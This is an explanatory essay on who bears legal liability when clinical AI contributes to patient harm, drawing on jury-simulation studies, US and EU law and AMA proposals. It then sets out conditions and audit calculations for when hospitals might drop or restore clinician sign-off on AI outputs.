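In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how the public would judge doctors who follow or reject AI advice. They asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and the patient had sued. The table shows how many participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty.

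| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. In the brain-bleed case, participants judged the radiologist less harshly for disagreeing with the AI when they learned how often its warnings were false. A hospital therefore has a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to know and record its system's false-alarm rate.

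Treatment advice can create different pressures. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults cases in which an AI recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose more favourably than doctors who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual dose gave doctors no similar protection.

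The law may be less tolerant of unusual treatment than those participants were. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen explain that doctors are generally liable when they depart from the accepted standard of care and injure someone. A cautious doctor would therefore reject an AI's unusual recommendation even if it were better for the patient, and use AI mainly to confirm existing plans.

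Liability can therefore push a reviewer in either direction, whatever the accuracy of the AI:

- **Towards accepting a warning.** Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless, although an AI calls it highly suspicious. Dismissing the warning means writing a justification and risking a lawsuit if the AI is right. Suppose only two in 100 such lumps are cancer and testing them all would do more harm than good. A doctor who dismissed all 100 warnings would have chosen well for the group, but could face two lawsuits in which the AI's warning was evidence.
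- **Towards rejecting unusual advice.** If an AI correctly suggests half the normal dose for a particular patient, the doctor is legally safer giving the normal one.

These experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberate together. The results are therefore better evidence of what doctors have reason to fear than of what a court would decide. That fear is enough to change how doctors review AI output, so a hospital could promise to defend any clinician who records a reasonable basis for overriding the AI.

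### Who is liable now

In the United States, ordinary negligence and product liability law still governs most injuries involving AI. A doctor can be liable for care below the professional standard. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, such as failing to act on known faults in a tool. A developer can be liable for a defective product or an inadequate warning. But makers of medical products can often argue that their duty was to warn the doctor, who then made the decision, and this argument is easier to make when a doctor signs off on each case.

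The contract between a developer and a hospital may also decide who pays. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AMA proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticized vendors' indemnification clauses, which move the cost of a claim from one party to another. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the proposal, which isn't law, as making each party accountable for its own part.

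The AMA also wants to limit physicians' liability for AI errors. This is fair when a doctor had no practical way to see the error. It is much harder to defend when a doctor approved a draft without reading it, because the AMA's case for doctors keeping final authority depends on them using that authority.

In the European Union, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. National law still determines the liability of doctors and hospitals. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

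Removing sign-off would leave fewer people to share the blame. The medical reference service epocrates notes that liability and regulation assume a supervising human, and that US payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's wider role delays decisions about issues like these. Hospitals can settle some of these issues in advance by contract. A developer that says its product is safe without a reviewer should be willing to accept liability when it is used that way.

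### Conditions for relaxing sign-off and restoring it

Before any patient receives an unreviewed output, independent experts can compare the AI's drafts with the approved versions, without knowing which is which. If the approved versions are clearly safer, the hospital should keep sign-off. If they are no safer, it can consider the other conditions in the table.

| Condition for relaxing sign-off | What should restore it |
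|---|---|
| The permission covers one task, a defined group of patients and one version of the software | A new version, task or group of patients |
| Severe errors are below a limit set in advance, and review doesn't reduce them further | Any severe error, until an investigation is complete, or an audit result above the limit |
| The software has passed tests with cases it should refer, including some with missing facts | A missed referral that could have caused severe harm |
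| Staff can discover and reverse a mistake before it does lasting damage | Late or incomplete audits, or errors that come to light only through injured patients |
| The hospital or developer has accepted liability in writing | The loss of that commitment or of the insurance behind it |
| Patients know that no clinician will check the output and can easily ask for one | Long waits for patients who ask |
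| Enough clinicians still do the task well without AI | A clear fall in their unaided results |

The people who decide whether to relax sign-off should not profit from faster approvals, and before seeing the results they should publish the highest rate of severe errors they will accept. If a hospital's experts notice 60% of severe errors, then by the 3/n rule they must review 5,000 cases without noticing one to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. Few hospitals will have that many cases of a rare task, which is a good reason to keep sign-off for rare tasks.

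After sign-off ends, a random audit can be slow to detect a new fault. Suppose the clinic sends 4,000 replies a month without review and experts check 5% of them. If an update then causes a severe error in one reply in 100, about 40 patients a month would receive a dangerous reply. There is an 87% chance that the 200 audited replies would include at least one of these errors, but if experts notice only 60% of the errors they see, the chance that they find any that month falls to 70%.

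The AMA has called for audits of insurers' AI tools every year and after major changes to the model. A yearly audit alone would be far too slow for this clinic, which would send 48,000 replies between audits. The clinic should bring back full review for the first few hundred replies after each update, and investigate complaints and emergency visits as they occur.

The clinician on duty should be able to restore sign-off without waiting for a committee. The clinic also needs a plan for who will read the replies, since checking them all takes about 67 hours a month. If it has given those hours to other work, it may have to send fewer replies until reviewers are available. The corrected software has to pass the same tests before sign-off can end again.
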